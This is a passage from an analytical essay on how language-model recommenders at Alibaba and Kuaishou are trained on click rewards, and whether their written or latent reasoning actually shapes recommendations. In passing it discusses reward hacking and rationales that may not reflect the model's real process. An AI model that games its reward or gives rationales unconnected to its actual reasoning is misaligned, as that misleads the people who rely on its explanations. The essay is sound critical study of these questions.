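V3 keeps the conditions but replaces the accuracy reward. Alibaba gives two reasons. One is that several lists often cover equally many of the user's later categories, which leaves the model nothing to learn from comparing them. The other is that Alibaba calculated the old reward outside the live system, where tags might score well but retrieve products that the ranker would rarely show. V3 therefore takes its reward from the production ranking model:

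*r*(ctr) = (1 / *K*) × Σ *s*ₖ

*R*(V3) = *r*(ctr) × 1[*R*(align) ≥ τ₁] × 1[*R*(div) ≥ τ₂] × 1[*R*(len) ≥ τ₃]

The system uses a list of tags to retrieve products, and the ranking model gives each product a click score. The highest score is *s*₁, the next highest is *s*₂, and so on. *K* is 100, so *r*(ctr) is the average of the 100 highest scores. The three brackets work as in V2.

The change from V2 to V3 can reverse which list does better. Suppose Lena goes on to look at running shoes, running socks, energy gels and blenders. Under V2, a list of marathon tags that covers the first three categories scores 0.75, and a list of gadgets that covers only blenders scores 0.25. Alibaba's formula counts each category once, even if she looks at ten blenders and one pair of socks. Under V3, the gadget list does better whenever the ranker gives its hundred best products higher click scores than the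 marathon list's.

V2's reward doesn't measure reflective interests either, and it would favour gadgets if Lena had looked at nothing else. But it at least gives a quiet interest the same weight as a tempting one. V3 trains the experts to suggest what the ranker already favours because, according to Alibaba's *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, supervised training only imitates a teacher and "cannot optimize business objectives".

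Alibaba recognizes the danger in another part of the system, V3's retrieval model, where a relevance loss helps keep the products relevant to the tags. But that loss doesn't ensure that the tags reflect what Lena wants. If the experts learn to write "mini blender for smoothies" instead of "cushioned marathon shoes", even a retrieval model that follows the tags perfectly will return blenders.

### Four lists for Lena

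RecGPT trains its experts with GRPO, which OneRec-Think also uses, so the click reward works by comparing several lists for the same input. V2 omits the division by the standard deviation, so a list's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

Suppose the planner has written a broad persona for Lena, describing an adviser on sport and home life for a runner who likes bargains. The expert writes four lists. The scores here are invented but close to the averages of 6% to 7% Alibaba reports for the products its models retrieve.

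| List of tags | Click score | Result of the conditions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon training | 0.050 | Passes | 0.050 | +0.005 |
| Flash-sale gadgets | 0.068 | Passes | 0.068 | +0.023 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.062 | Passes | 0.062 | +0.017 |
| Ten nearly identical blenders | 0.071 | Fails on diversity | 0 | −0.045 |

The average reward is (0.050 + 0.068 + 0.062 + 0) / 4 = 0.045. The marathon list and the gadget list both have a positive advantage, but the gadget list's advantage is more than four times as large, so training shifts the expert towards gadgets. This shift involves no error about Lena, who both runs and likes gadgets.

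The marathon list has a positive advantage only because the fourth list failed. Failures should become less common as training continues. If the expert replaces the blenders with another mixed list that earns 0.062, the average rises to 0.0605 and the marathon list's advantage becomes −0.0105. Training then makes the expert less likely to suggest what Lena needs for her race.

Because the reward uses only the hundred highest scores, some tags may have no effect on it. Suppose an expert writes five gadget tags and five marathon tags, and the gadget tags alone retrieve a hundred products that outscore all the shoes retrieved by the marathon tags. The marathon tags then neither raise nor lower the reward. They could persist as an easy way to meet the diversity condition, though the click score gives the expert no reason to make them good.

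The example also depends on the broad persona. If the planner had given Lena a separate running expert, the gadget list would probably fail on alignment, and the click score would compare different kinds of running equipment. It might then favour brightly coloured socks over a plain pair that prevents blisters, but it couldn't replace running with kitchen gadgets. Alibaba describes the click reward for the experts but not for the planner, so the planner may keep interests that earn few clicks. That might not last, because Alibaba says in the V2 report that it wants to train the agents jointly with reinforcement learning.

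### Competition for the screen

Even if the experts produce good marathon tags, the resulting products have to compete for exposure. V2 treats products from the language-model channel as exploration and those from its existing channel as a safer source of revenue. The threshold rule described earlier comes from this problem:

maximize Σ *x*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − (λ/2) × Σ *x*ᵢ²

subject to

Σ [*x*ᵢ*o*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢ)ō] ≥ *C*

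*Q* ≤ Σ *x*ᵢ ≤ *P*

0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1

Here *x*ᵢ is the probability that product *i* gets exposure. As before, *s*ᵢ and *o*ᵢ are its predicted revenue from clicks and from sales, and ō is the average of the *o*ᵢ. The term with λ discourages the system from concentrating exposure on a few products. *C* is now the minimum sales revenue that Alibaba requires. *Q* and *P* are the minimum and maximum amounts of exposure for the channel.

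The solution gives each product a combined score *h*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + α(*o*ᵢ − ō) + *r*, the left-hand side of the threshold rule. The sales requirement determines the weight α, and the exposure limits determine *r*. A product gets full exposure if *h*ᵢ is greater than λ and none if *h*ᵢ is negative. In between, the exact solution sets *x*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ/λ.

Suppose λ is 1, and the combined scores are 1.1 for a blender and 0.7 for marathon shoes. The exact solution always gives the blender exposure and gives the shoes exposure with a probability of 70%. To save time in the live system, Alibaba rounds every probability below 1 down to zero, so the blender still gets exposure but the shoes get none.

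The minimum *Q* guarantees some of the language model's less obvious suggestions a chance, which may well bring Lena more variety. But no term represents how well a product fits her inferred intent, except insofar as a good fit makes her more likely to click or buy.

### Inferred interests in an advertising system

The most direct evidence that inferred interests can serve a commercial ranker comes from advertising. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes RPORec, a system developed at Kuaishou. A language model reads a user's history, writes a chain of thought, and describes an item the user may want. A separate recommendation head turns the history, reasoning and description into vectors and uses them to score real items. The developers first train the head while keeping the language model fixed. They then fix the head and use its scores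 to reward the language model:

*r* = *r*(fmt) × [α₀*r*(fmt) + α₁*r*(clean) + α₂*r*(rank) + α₃*r*(sim) + α₄*r*(comp) + α₅*r*(ent)]

The α values are weights, and the other terms measure the following:

- *r*(fmt) is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if it doesn't, so a badly formatted answer earns nothing.
- *r*(clean) falls as the model adds text outside the reasoning and the answer.
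- *r*(rank) depends on where the head ranks the item the user actually chose next, among a sample of others. With one correct item, the standard formula is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place and 0.5 for third.
- *r*(sim) is 1 if a summary of the reasoning is close enough in meaning to the original.
- *r*(comp) is the length of that summary divided by the length of the original. It rewards reasoning that is already concise.
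- *r*(ent) compares the model's uncertainty at its most uncertain 20% of tokens with its average uncertainty. It is higher when a few decisions stand out in otherwise confident reasoning.

Only the reward term *r*(rank) uses the person's later behaviour, and no term checks whether the reasoning is true of that person. In one example, the rewards for reasoning quality turned a rambling passage about an album into a single sentence, which describes the album and adds that it has a strong emotional impact "that the user may prefer". The new sentence contains almost no hypothesis about the listener.

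In the live advertising system, the language model analyses users' profiles and histories in advance. The system stores the language model's reasoning and predicted interests, converts them into vectors, and gives these to the ranking model as extra information about each user. Kuaishou's developers ran a seven-day A/B test on 10% of traffic, covering about 40 million users and 2.1 billion ad impressions. Revenue was 1.348% higher than with the existing ranking model, and a measure of value to advertisers was 1.058% higher.

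This result supports the engagement view quite well, because revenue rose when a commercial ranker used the language model's account of the user. It doesn't show that users were worse off, since an advert for shoes that Lena needs may both earn more and be more welcome than an irrelevant one. The developers don't report whether people were happier with the adverts. The test also can't separate the value of inferring intent from the value of adding more information about the user's history in any form.

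*From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) uses a click reward to train a language model that suggests search queries. A second model predicts the probability of a click on each suggestion, given the user's query and the earlier suggestions, and the reward is the sum of these probabilities. The paper describes aligning the model with clicks as crucial to both engagement and user experience, although it also describes clicks as random, noisy and unbalanced. If Lena types "marathon shoes", the ability to interpret her query helps the model suggest both today's discounts and advice on finding the right fit, but the suggestion about discounts could receive a higher reward.

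### What the conditions protect

Alibaba's strongest reply is that RecGPT optimizes for clicks only within limits. The conditions do restrict it, since a list that fails any of them gets no reward, however high its click score, but each condition protects something rather specific.

The length condition is the simplest. In V2, a tag gets full marks for 6 to 11 words, half marks for 4, 5, 12 or 13, and none otherwise. The system averages these marks across the list. This keeps tags detailed enough to retrieve suitable products, but it doesn't test what they describe. "Compact half-price blender for quick morning smoothies" gets full marks, and so does a description of marathon shoes of the same length.

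To measure diversity, the system turns each tag into a vector and calculates how much the tags differ in meaning, on average. This protects Lena from ten nearly identical blenders, but not from a blender, a milk frother, a desk lamp and a phone stand, even if she taps all four for the same reason. The diversity condition could be harder to meet with a list for her marathon, because running shoes, socks and belts are close in meaning.

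The alignment condition offers the most protection. It applies the standards that V1 used to filter its tags, so a tag that Alibaba's model based on a stereotype should get a low score. But the score is an average across the list, so several good tags can offset a poor one.

To produce this score in V2, Alibaba uses separate language models to assess the tags against each standard. Another language model combines their verdicts into "superior", "average" or "bad", and any serious failure makes the result "bad". A smaller reward model then learns to give higher scores to outputs with better verdicts. Human annotators supply some of the training labels, and Alibaba creates other examples of bad output automatically by pairing tags with the wrong user. The trained judge agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time on which tags were superior.

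Such a model can learn not to suggest cat food to somebody without a cat, but it is much less likely to learn that flash-sale gadgets are a poor suggestion for Lena, because they fit her history. The score is based on the preferences of annotators judging tags, not of shoppers looking back on what the system showed them.

Alibaba's evaluation blurs this difference. Alibaba reports that V2 improved the rate at which tags passed human evaluation by 24%. The corresponding result in its tables appears to be the hit rate, which rose from 26.29% to 32.60%, also a 24% improvement. Alibaba also uses the hit rate to compare two ways of training the human-preference model. A model of human standards that leads to better predictions of behaviour is useful, but this comparison doesn't test whether the model protects people when those standards conflict with their behaviour.

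### Other limits on the drift

Reinforcement learning in V2 also includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that supervised training produced. A standard result shows how much this can matter. If training balances the reward *R* perfectly against a penalty of strength β, the final probability of a list is proportional to

P(list before reinforcement learning) × exp(*R* / β)

Suppose the marathon and gadget lists start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.018. The gadget list ends up about six times as likely as the marathon list if β is 0.01, but only about 20% more likely if β is 0.1. Alibaba doesn't publish β, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Alibaba describes the penalty as a protection against *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward in ways its designers didn't intend. But V3's reward encourages choosing products with high click scores, so doing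 more of that isn't reward hacking in this sense.

In Alibaba's offline tests, reinforcement learning led to moderate increases in two measures. The average click-through rate of V3's top 100 retrieved products rose from 6.49% to 6.79%, and the hit rate for categories that users later clicked rose from 34.6% to 36.9%. Some increase in click-through rate is unsurprising because that measure is very close to the reward itself. The experts may have become better at inferring what people want or shifted towards things that people readily click. Alibaba doesn't report how the mix of interests changed, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

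A defender could also point out that shops care about purchases, and that buying something takes more thought than tapping on it. Milli and colleagues likewise argue that some kinds of engagement are better evidence of value than others, and that an explicit like counts for more than a click. In V3's live test, sales rose more than the click-through rate did, which Alibaba interprets as a better match with what shoppers intended to buy. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that RecGPT only produces idle clicks.

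This argument is less convincing as a defence of V3's reward, which includes a click score but no separate term for purchases. People can also buy on impulse, particularly when they see a countdown clock. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* includes purchases among the engagement signals that can harm users when optimized. Gross merchandise value, one of Alibaba's main measures of sales, includes returned orders under the V2 report's definition, so a blender that Lena buys at 12:20 a.m. and sends back on Thursday would still count.

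### Training the ranker on something else

The most hopeful reply is that the objective does matter, so it should be changed. V3's training method only needs a ranker that gives a useful number, which doesn't have to be a click score. Suppose Taobao trained a ranker to predict whether shoppers would still be glad of a purchase a month later, and it scored the first three of Lena's lists 0.060, 0.030 and 0.050. With the failed list still at zero, the average of the four would be 0.035.

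| List of tags | Advantage with the click score | Advantage with the new score |
|---|---|---|
| Marathon training | +0.005 | +0.025 |
| Flash-sale gadgets | +0.023 | −0.005 |
| A mixture of the two | +0.017 | +0.015 |
| Ten nearly identical blenders | −0.045 | −0.035 |

The same language model, with the same inferences about Lena, would now learn to favour the marathon list. The more it correctly inferred about her, the better it would be at finding things she was glad to have. The engagement view is therefore an objection to one use of inferred intent, not to inferring intent itself.

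Milli and colleagues want objectives to use engagement only so far as it relates to value, but they acknowledge that such an objective is hard to specify. A poor replacement target can cause new problems. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) gives the example of a platform that switches from clicks to time spent in the app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. If Taobao rewarded its recommender for purchases that people keep, the recommender might learn to promote items too cheap to be worth returning.

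Replacing the gadget list with the marathon list would also have a commercial cost, reducing the average click score in Lena's case from 0.068 to 0.050, or by about a quarter. The loss could be smaller in practice, because a shop can show items from both lists on the same screen. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, a system that can suggest several items at once can place riskier but potentially more valuable items beside popular ones with little loss of short-term engagement. Taobao could show Lena the marathon shoes next to the blender and ask her a month later which one she is still glad of.

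## Whether the written reasoning changes the recommendation

People who hope that inferring intent will serve users and people who worry that it will exploit them both assume that the inference affects what users see. Suppose a recommender writes that Lena is training for a marathon and then recommends running shoes. It might have recommended the same shoes without writing anything. The extra computation involved in writing might have helped, whatever the words said, and then a paragraph about gardening would have helped as much. Or the words might have led it to recommend the shoes even though they were wrong and the runner is Lena's husband.

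It helps to ask separately whether written reasoning makes recommendations more accurate, whether the content of that reasoning causes the gain, and whether the user really has the interest it describes. Most published evidence is about accuracy, which researchers measure by checking whether the system predicted what a user did next.

### Turning the reasoning on and off

Liu and colleagues presented OneRec-Think as evidence that reasoning raises accuracy. They tested it on Amazon reviews of beauty products. The item the user chose next was among the model's top five 4.60% of the time after basic training, 5.32% after further training to connect item codes with text, and 5.63% after training to reason as well. But these figures come from three separately trained versions, and the last had extra training as well as a chain of thought. Either could explain its advantage.

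A more direct test is to run the same trained model with thinking mode on and off. Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* records no significant advantage from thinking in either OneRec-Think or OpenOneRec.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for OpenOneRec in *Why Thinking Hurts*. They ran both sizes of the model on Kuaishou's benchmark data and measured recall, here the share of the items a user later engaged with that appeared in the model's top five recommendations.

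| OpenOneRec model | Type of item | Non-thinking mode | Thinking mode | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Adverts | 1.78% | 1.14% | −36% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Products | 1.95% | 1.45% | −26% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Videos | 1.18% | 1.16% | −2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Adverts | 2.33% | 1.23% | −47% |
| 8 billion parameters | Products | 2.43% | 1.71% | −30% |
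| 8 billion parameters | Videos | 1.50% | 1.50% | Less than −1% |

The paper's abstract mentions losses of up to 25%, but its full results include the 47% loss for adverts. The results for videos may look better only because the model often skips the chain of thought for them, even in thinking mode.

OneReason was Kuaishou's attempt to fix this. Even after Kuaishou changed the earlier training, the model did worse in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode when reinforcement learning mixed all four types of item, but consistently better when each run covered a single type. The team reports that the final model, which combines the specialists from those separate runs, does better with a chain of thought on several of Kuaishou's business benchmarks. So the same kind of reasoning could help or hurt depending on how the last stage of training was organized.

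Much of OneReason's improvement over its predecessors may be unrelated to writing out a chain of thought. In a test with a smaller model, Kuaishou changed only the pre-training data and checked how often at least one correct item appeared among the top 64. The figure rose from 2.29% to 8.56% for live streams, from 9.06% to 10.84% for adverts, and from 1.15% to 1.65% for products. It stayed almost the same for videos, going from 0.65% to 0.66%.

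The team also found that replacing some plain training examples with ones that included reasoning, while keeping the number of training tokens equal, improved non-thinking mode in several domains. A model trained on many explanations of why runners buy things might be able to recommend the shoes from Lena's history without writing out its reasoning first. In that case the reasoning would be useful in training, and the paragraph the model writes for Lena might add little.

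Kuaishou calls the evidence "behavioral" and says it can't tell whether the benefit comes from learning to compress a long history into a few interests, from learning to reason, or from some interaction between the two.

### When the text crowds out the history

Zhang and colleagues attribute OpenOneRec's losses to what they call *linguistic inertia*. When a passage of ordinary language comes between the user's history and the recommendation, the model relies more on the passage and less on the item codes in the history.

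The researchers first examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it generates the next one. When the model generated the recommended item, a chain of thought reduced the share of attention on the item codes in the user's history by 9.6% for products and 15.5% for adverts. Some reduction is expected because a longer input gives the model more to attend to. When the researchers cut the chain to 32 tokens, the share for products returned to its level in non-thinking mode.

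Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not whether that information changes its answer. The researchers therefore also compared the scores that the model gives to possible item codes, using two differences:

δ = score(history and text) − score(history alone)

*b* = score(text alone) − score(history alone)

If adding the text pushes the scores towards what the text alone would produce, δ and *b* should be positively correlated. For products, their correlation was 0.68. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both differences subtract the same scores, which would produce a correlation of 0.5 even if the three sets of scores were unrelated and equally spread out.

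In the more informative masking tests, the researchers replaced up to 90% of the tokens in the chain of thought with a meaningless marker. If the model had been following the argument in the text, its attention should have shifted back to the history, but the share of attention on the history's item codes rose by only 1.5% for products. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from having a long passage in that position, whatever it says.

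Thinking mode also did more damage on the later, more specific tokens of an item's code. For adverts, it gave the correct first token a worse rank than non-thinking mode did in 59.4% of cases, rising to 64.4% for the second token and 68.8% for the third. Products showed the same pattern. A sentence about Lena's long-distance running may be enough to suggest running shoes, but it leaves out most of what her history implies about which pair to recommend.

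If this diagnosis is right, a shorter text should do less harm. Zhang and colleagues used a separate language model to reduce each chain of thought to one sentence about the user's preference. With that sentence in place of the full chain, the smaller model's recall was 1.83% for adverts and 2.05% for products, slightly better than in non-thinking mode. So the chains seem to have contained something useful. But the separate model has seven billion parameters, over four times as many as the recommender, and it may have added information that wasn't in the chains.

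A second correction raised recall further, to 1.91% and 2.13%. The system hides part of the user's history, generates a new chain of thought from what remains, and scores the items again. It then subtracts a fraction of these scores from the original ones:

final score = score(full history and summary) − α × score(damaged history and new text)

Items that the model would recommend while knowing little about the user move down in the ranking relative to items that depend on her full history. This adjustment works by limiting the influence of the text, so the additional gain is hard to attribute to reasoning.

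### What RecGPT-V3's comparison includes

Alibaba's results look more favourable to reasoning. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* adds the components one at a time and reports the category hit rate (HR@30) and the average click-through rate of the top 100 products that the output retrieves.

| Version | HR@30 | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 22.76% | Not applicable |
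| Qwen3-14B with its built-in reasoning | 23.47% | Not applicable |
| Alibaba's foundation model without reasoning | 30.50% | 6.24% |
| With written reasoning | 35.08% | 6.38% |
| With latent reasoning | 34.62% | 6.49% |
| With latent reasoning and reinforcement learning | 36.93% | 6.79% |

Turning on Qwen3-14B's own reasoning, with no other change, raised the hit rate by 0.7 percentage points. Training the model on item codes and shopping data raised it by 7.7 points without reasoning, and adding written reasoning after that training raised it by another 4.6 points.

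But besides changing the reasoning, that last step trained the model to imitate the item tags of its larger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. If DeepSeek suggests blister plasters for shoppers like Lena, the smaller model could learn to suggest them too, even without learning to explain why. To separate these effects, Alibaba could train another version on DeepSeek's tags alone. If that version also reached 35%, the gain would come from the teacher's tags, while a result near 30% would make the case for reasoning much stronger.

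In the final row, Alibaba applied reinforcement learning only to the latent version, so that version's lead over written reasoning doesn't show that latent reasoning is better. Before reinforcement learning, written reasoning had the higher hit rate, while latent reasoning had the higher click-through rate.

*ThinkRec* (2025), a paper on an academic recommender, reports an even larger effect. Without training on reasoning, the model's score on a book dataset fell from 0.5705 to 0.4692. The score measures how well the model ranks the items each user liked above the ones they didn't, and random ordering would get about 0.5. Falling below 0.5 suggests that removing the reasoning disrupted the rest of the system. The model did better when its developers also removed a component that specializes in different groups of users. They say that without reasoning, the task becomes simple yes-or-no classification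 and the specialized component overfits to superficial patterns.

### Changing the words

*Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (He, Collins and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison closer to the one missing from Alibaba's report. It compares versions of a small Qwen3 model trained on Amazon beauty products. One version predicts the next item directly, and several others write a rationale first. The training rationales came from fixed templates or from Google's Gemini models.

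Direct prediction put the right item in the top five 5.33% of the time. None of the versions that wrote rationales did better. The best reached 5.26%, using whichever of several rationales made the correct item most likely. Free-form rationales from the smaller Gemini model gave 5.20%, and those from the larger one only 4.22%, so a stronger teacher does not guarantee better recommendations. Written reasoning improved recommendations only after reinforcement learning, which fits Kuaishou's experience.

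The researchers then edited the rationales, which changed the recommendations. When they gave a trained model rationales that a teacher had written after being given the correct answer, the model's success rate rose to 11.65%. Deleting five random words lowered it to 9.50%. Deleting the correct item's category lowered it to 5.40%, about the same as direct prediction.

This is good evidence that the text can affect the recommendation, but it also shows how much of the apparent benefit can come from a hint. If the rationale states that Lena's next purchase will be shoes, finding the right pair is much easier. In real use, nobody has that information, so the model has to predict the category itself.

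These results fit poorly with part of the researchers' own explanation. They found that text tokens and item codes drift apart in the model's internal space during training, and they argue that text therefore has limited influence on item codes. Yet removing one category name from the text more than halved the success rate. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that OpenOneRec relies on text too much. The two groups tested different models with very different amounts of training, so each could be right about its own model. Both sets of results are also consistent with the text steering the model strongly towards a category but helping little with the choice of item within it.

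He, Collins and colleagues propose PauseRec, which replaces written reasoning with a few copies of a trainable "pause" token between the user's history and the recommendation. The training loss depends only on the item that follows, so the pauses don't have to represent a motive or anything else that people could read. They give the network extra steps of computation. PauseRec did up to 6.22% better than the versions with written rationales and was up to 71.3% faster. A system can therefore benefit from extra computation before recommending an item, even if it produces no hypothesis about the user.

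Kuaishou has some evidence that the written reasoning does affect the recommendation. When it varied the number of interest points in OneReason's training examples, thinking mode did better with one, three or five than with ten or twenty, for videos, products, adverts and live streams alike. The organization of the reasoning evidently matters. But Kuaishou trained each variant separately, so the result doesn't show whether changing the interests in a finished chain of thought would change the recommendation.

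### Measuring one sentence at a time

The method that Li and colleagues call *predictive gain* comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. Their system splits a chain of thought at the ends of sentences. After each sentence, it calculates how likely the model would be to generate the code of the item that the user actually chose:

ℓⱼ = (1 / *L*) × Σ log P(*y*ₗ | *H*, first *j* sentences, *y*₍<ₗ₎)

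gain of sentence *j* = ℓⱼ − ℓⱼ₋₁

*H* is the user's history, *L* is the number of tokens in the item's code, and *y*ₗ is the token at position *l*. The subscript < again means all earlier tokens of the code. The starting value, ℓ₀, uses the history alone. A positive gain means the sentence made the chosen item more likely, and the gains add up to the effect of the whole chain.

Suppose Lena buys marathon shoes with a three-token code. From her history alone, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.10. It then writes two sentences:

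| Reasoning so far | Probability of each correct token | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | |
| "She is preparing for a long race." | 0.20 | +0.69 |
| "She also likes discounted kitchen goods." | 0.15 | −0.29 |

The total gain is about 0.41. The probability of the full code rises from 0.10³, or 0.1%, to 0.15³, or about 0.34%, so the reasoning as a whole helped. The second sentence lowered the probability, although it is just as true of Lena as the first. If she had bought the blender, the signs of the two sentences' gains might well have been reversed.

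Correct reasoning can also have no measurable effect. A sentence about the race adds nothing if the model has already picked up the same pattern from Lena's history. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may also not have learned to use its own reasoning. They therefore train it further to predict the chosen item from a chain of thought, with most weight on chains whose total gain is close to zero.

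They use the gains as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a helpful sentence earns credit even when a later one spoils its effect. Under conventional rewards, sentences that helped and sentences that hurt were about equally common. The new reward made the helpful ones relatively more common. The resulting system outperformed competing methods on three public datasets, and reasoning substantially improved its recommendations. The researchers also prove that raising the expected gain lowers an upper limit on the model's ranking error.

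Of the training methods discussed here, this one most directly encourages the model to use its written reasoning, but it rewards that reasoning only for predicting behaviour. "She finds it hard to resist a countdown after midnight" could have a large gain on many of Lena's evenings, and so could a false story that happens to mention the right product. A model trained this way may learn to write itself useful hints, some of which may describe the person poorly.

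### Searching the catalogue for a stated interest

Predictive gain measures how the text affects the model that wrote it. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Di and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a separate search engine can find the right item from the interests the model states.

Their model writes a summary of the user's history, then a list of possible future interests, each with references to past items, and finally the code of a recommended item. The system removes the references and sends each interest to a fixed search engine as a query. An interest counts as a hit if the item the user chose next is among the top *K* results:

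hit = 1 if rank(chosen item | interest) ≤ *K*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model lists "insulated water bottles", "cushioned marathon shoes", "smoothie blenders" and "foam rollers", then recommends a blender, but Lena buys the shoes. A reward based only on the final item would count the whole answer as a failure. This method gives the second line credit because a search for it finds the shoes. The other three lines and the blender's code get none of that credit. If none of the four lines had found the shoes but another attempt at the same case had, all four would share a penalty.

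In the example, the model wrote down the right idea and then recommended something else. This can happen because the model has access to Lena's full history as well as its own text. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional restriction that limits the final recommendation to items that the searches found, so a product that matches none of the stated interests can't appear. The text then affects what can be recommended, much as RecGPT's tags help determine which products enter retrieval.

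The method improved recommendations on three sets of Amazon data. The researchers also ran an oracle test on video games, in which they generated the recommendation from the stated interest that was relevant to the correct item. This improved both recall and ranking. Picking that interest required knowing the correct item, so the test shows what a system could gain if it could identify which of its hypotheses applied. Lena really does like running, cooking and bargains, so most of the difficulty in recommending something to her is working out which interest applies.

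A successful search doesn't establish why the user wanted the item, since "shoes for her first marathon" and "a present for a husband who runs" could retrieve the same pair. As in the earlier systems, the teacher model, here GPT-4o, saw the chosen item before it wrote the training examples.

In the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, human annotators judged that 82.89% of 2,514 labels in the system's memory correctly described a pattern in the user's behaviour, and that 95.27% of 21,268 references pointed to actions that belonged to the pattern. These are fairly good results for summaries of a shopping record. But if a couple shares an account, a label such as "Outdoor Running" could pass both checks without showing which of them runs, and the annotators couldn't ask. Better recommendations wouldn't reveal a mistake about who runs either, as long as someone in the household kept buying running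 shoes.

### Reading the latent tokens back

RecGPT-V3 raises a further difficulty because its experts reason in latent tokens. Alibaba says the system can decode these tokens into a "faithful, human-readable rationale", which would mean that the rationale describes the process that produced the tags.

As noted earlier, the decoder also sees the input *x* and the finished tags *y*, which may be enough for a plausible story. To find out what the latent tokens *z* contribute, Alibaba would need to compare

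log P(reasoning text | *x*, *z*, *y*) − log P(reasoning text | *x*, *y*)

with the second decoder trained to work without them. If the difference is close to zero, the rationale comes from the input and the output. The report's appendix on decoding gives three worked examples but includes no version without the latent tokens and no score for accuracy.

In one example, a woman is looking for summer clothes, and the decoder has to recover two hidden blocks of reasoning. Its answer mentions a French-style blue shirt and soft-soled nurse shoes. Both products also appear in the reasoning that the decoder could still read, so their presence in the answer doesn't show whether it recovered anything from the tokens.

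A more basic reason for doubt is that the latent tokens themselves may not contain anything about the user. Alibaba describes them as new entries in the model's vocabulary, and its examples show them as numbered placeholders. A vocabulary entry normally has the same vector every time it appears. If these tokens work that way, Lena's first placeholder is identical to everyone else's and can't contain anything about her, including the marathon. The number of placeholders could still indicate roughly how long the reasoning was.

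The placeholders could still be useful, because the network can draw on Lena's history as it processes each one and compute internal values specific to her, much as PauseRec may do with its pauses. But Alibaba's decoder works from a new prompt that contains the input, the placeholders and the output. It would have to recompute those values under different instructions, with the tags it was supposed to explain already in the prompt.

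Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that changes only the internal values. They would give the running expert Lena's case and record the values at the placeholders. They would then replace these with values from a run in which her persona describes a beach trip instead of a race, and let the model finish its tags from Lena's original input. A decoder that sees only the internal values would write the rationale. For comparison, they would also insert random values of similar size, since almost any disturbance might change the output somewhat.

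If the rationale switched from the race to the beach and the tags switched from marathon shoes to sandals, that would be strong evidence that the latent reasoning guides the choice and that the decoder can turn it into text. If only the rationale switched, the tokens would contain information that the decoder can turn into text but the recommendation doesn't use. If only the tags switched, the tokens would affect the recommendation, but the rationale wouldn't reflect that effect.

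The same experiment is much easier with OneReason, because its reasoning is already text. A researcher could change "preparing for a race" to "packing for the beach" in the finished chain of thought, keep Lena's history unchanged, and see whether the model still recommends the running shoes.

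## What live experiments and user studies have measured

An offline test can only check whether a system predicts what people did while another system chose what they saw. Alibaba and Kuaishou ran A/B tests to find out how behaviour changes when the new system chooses. These tests give two randomly chosen groups of users different systems and compare what they do. Random assignment makes the tests good evidence about behaviour, but the companies mostly measured clicks, sales and time spent.

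### Three tests on Taobao

Alibaba tested each version of RecGPT on the "Guess What You Like" feed, sending 1% of traffic to the new version and 1% to the comparison system. It compared V1 with its existing recommender, V2 with V1, and V3 with V2.

The V1 test covered only the most active third of users. The *RecGPT Technical Report* describes it as a one-month experiment but dates the published results from 17 to 20 June 2025. That period includes 18 June, the main day of one of China's largest annual online sales, when shoppers may behave differently than usual. The V2 test lasted two weeks. Alibaba gives no duration for the V3 test.

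Alibaba reports separate V2 and V3 results for the product grid, which contains only products, and the main feed, which also includes adverts, live streams and other content. All figures in the table are relative percentage changes.

| Measure | V1 | V2, grid | V2, feed | V3, grid | V3, feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | +6.33 | +3.01 | +1.50 | +0.98 | +1.00 |
| Visits to product pages | +9.47 | +3.64 | +1.29 | +3.08 | +1.28 |
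| Time spent on recommended items | +4.82 | – | – | – | – |
| Products added to cart | +3.91 | +3.47 | +0.99 | – | – |
| Value of completed purchases | – | +2.11 | +0.34 | – | – |
| Number of completed purchases | – | – | – | +3.10 | +1.97 |
| Gross sales value | – | +3.39 | +1.53 | +7.51 | +3.97 |
| Diversity of categories shown | +0.11 | – | – | – | – |
| Diversity of categories clicked | +6.96 | – | – | – | – |
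| Share of products new to the user | – | +11.46 | +4.49 | – | – |
| Users who click each day | +3.72 | – | – | – | – |
| Users active each day | – | – | – | – | +0.56 |
| Retention at 14 days | – | – | +0.04 | – | – |
| Retention at 30 days | – | – | +0.05 | – | – |

The V2 figures come from the detailed results in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report*. The gain in click-through rate is given as 2.98% in the abstract and 4.68% in the conclusion, and Alibaba doesn't explain the difference. Alibaba also doesn't publish margins of error for any of the three tests, so the smallest changes are hard to interpret.

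Click-through rate and visits to product pages are the only metrics Alibaba reported for all three versions. It also reported diversity for V1 and novelty for V2, but neither for V3, the first version to reward the language model for high click scores. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether that reward made recommendations narrower.

The results for V3's grid also include a 2.02% rise in page views, Alibaba's measure of overall browsing. This helps to explain the 3.08% rise in visits to product pages. If page views here count the products shown, then

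visits to product pages = products shown × click-through rate

and 1.0202 × 1.0098 is about 1.030, very close to the reported 1.031. About two-thirds of the extra visits would then come from people looking through more products, and only a third from a higher chance of clicking on each one. Lena might look further because the products have become more interesting, or because she still hasn't found her shoes.

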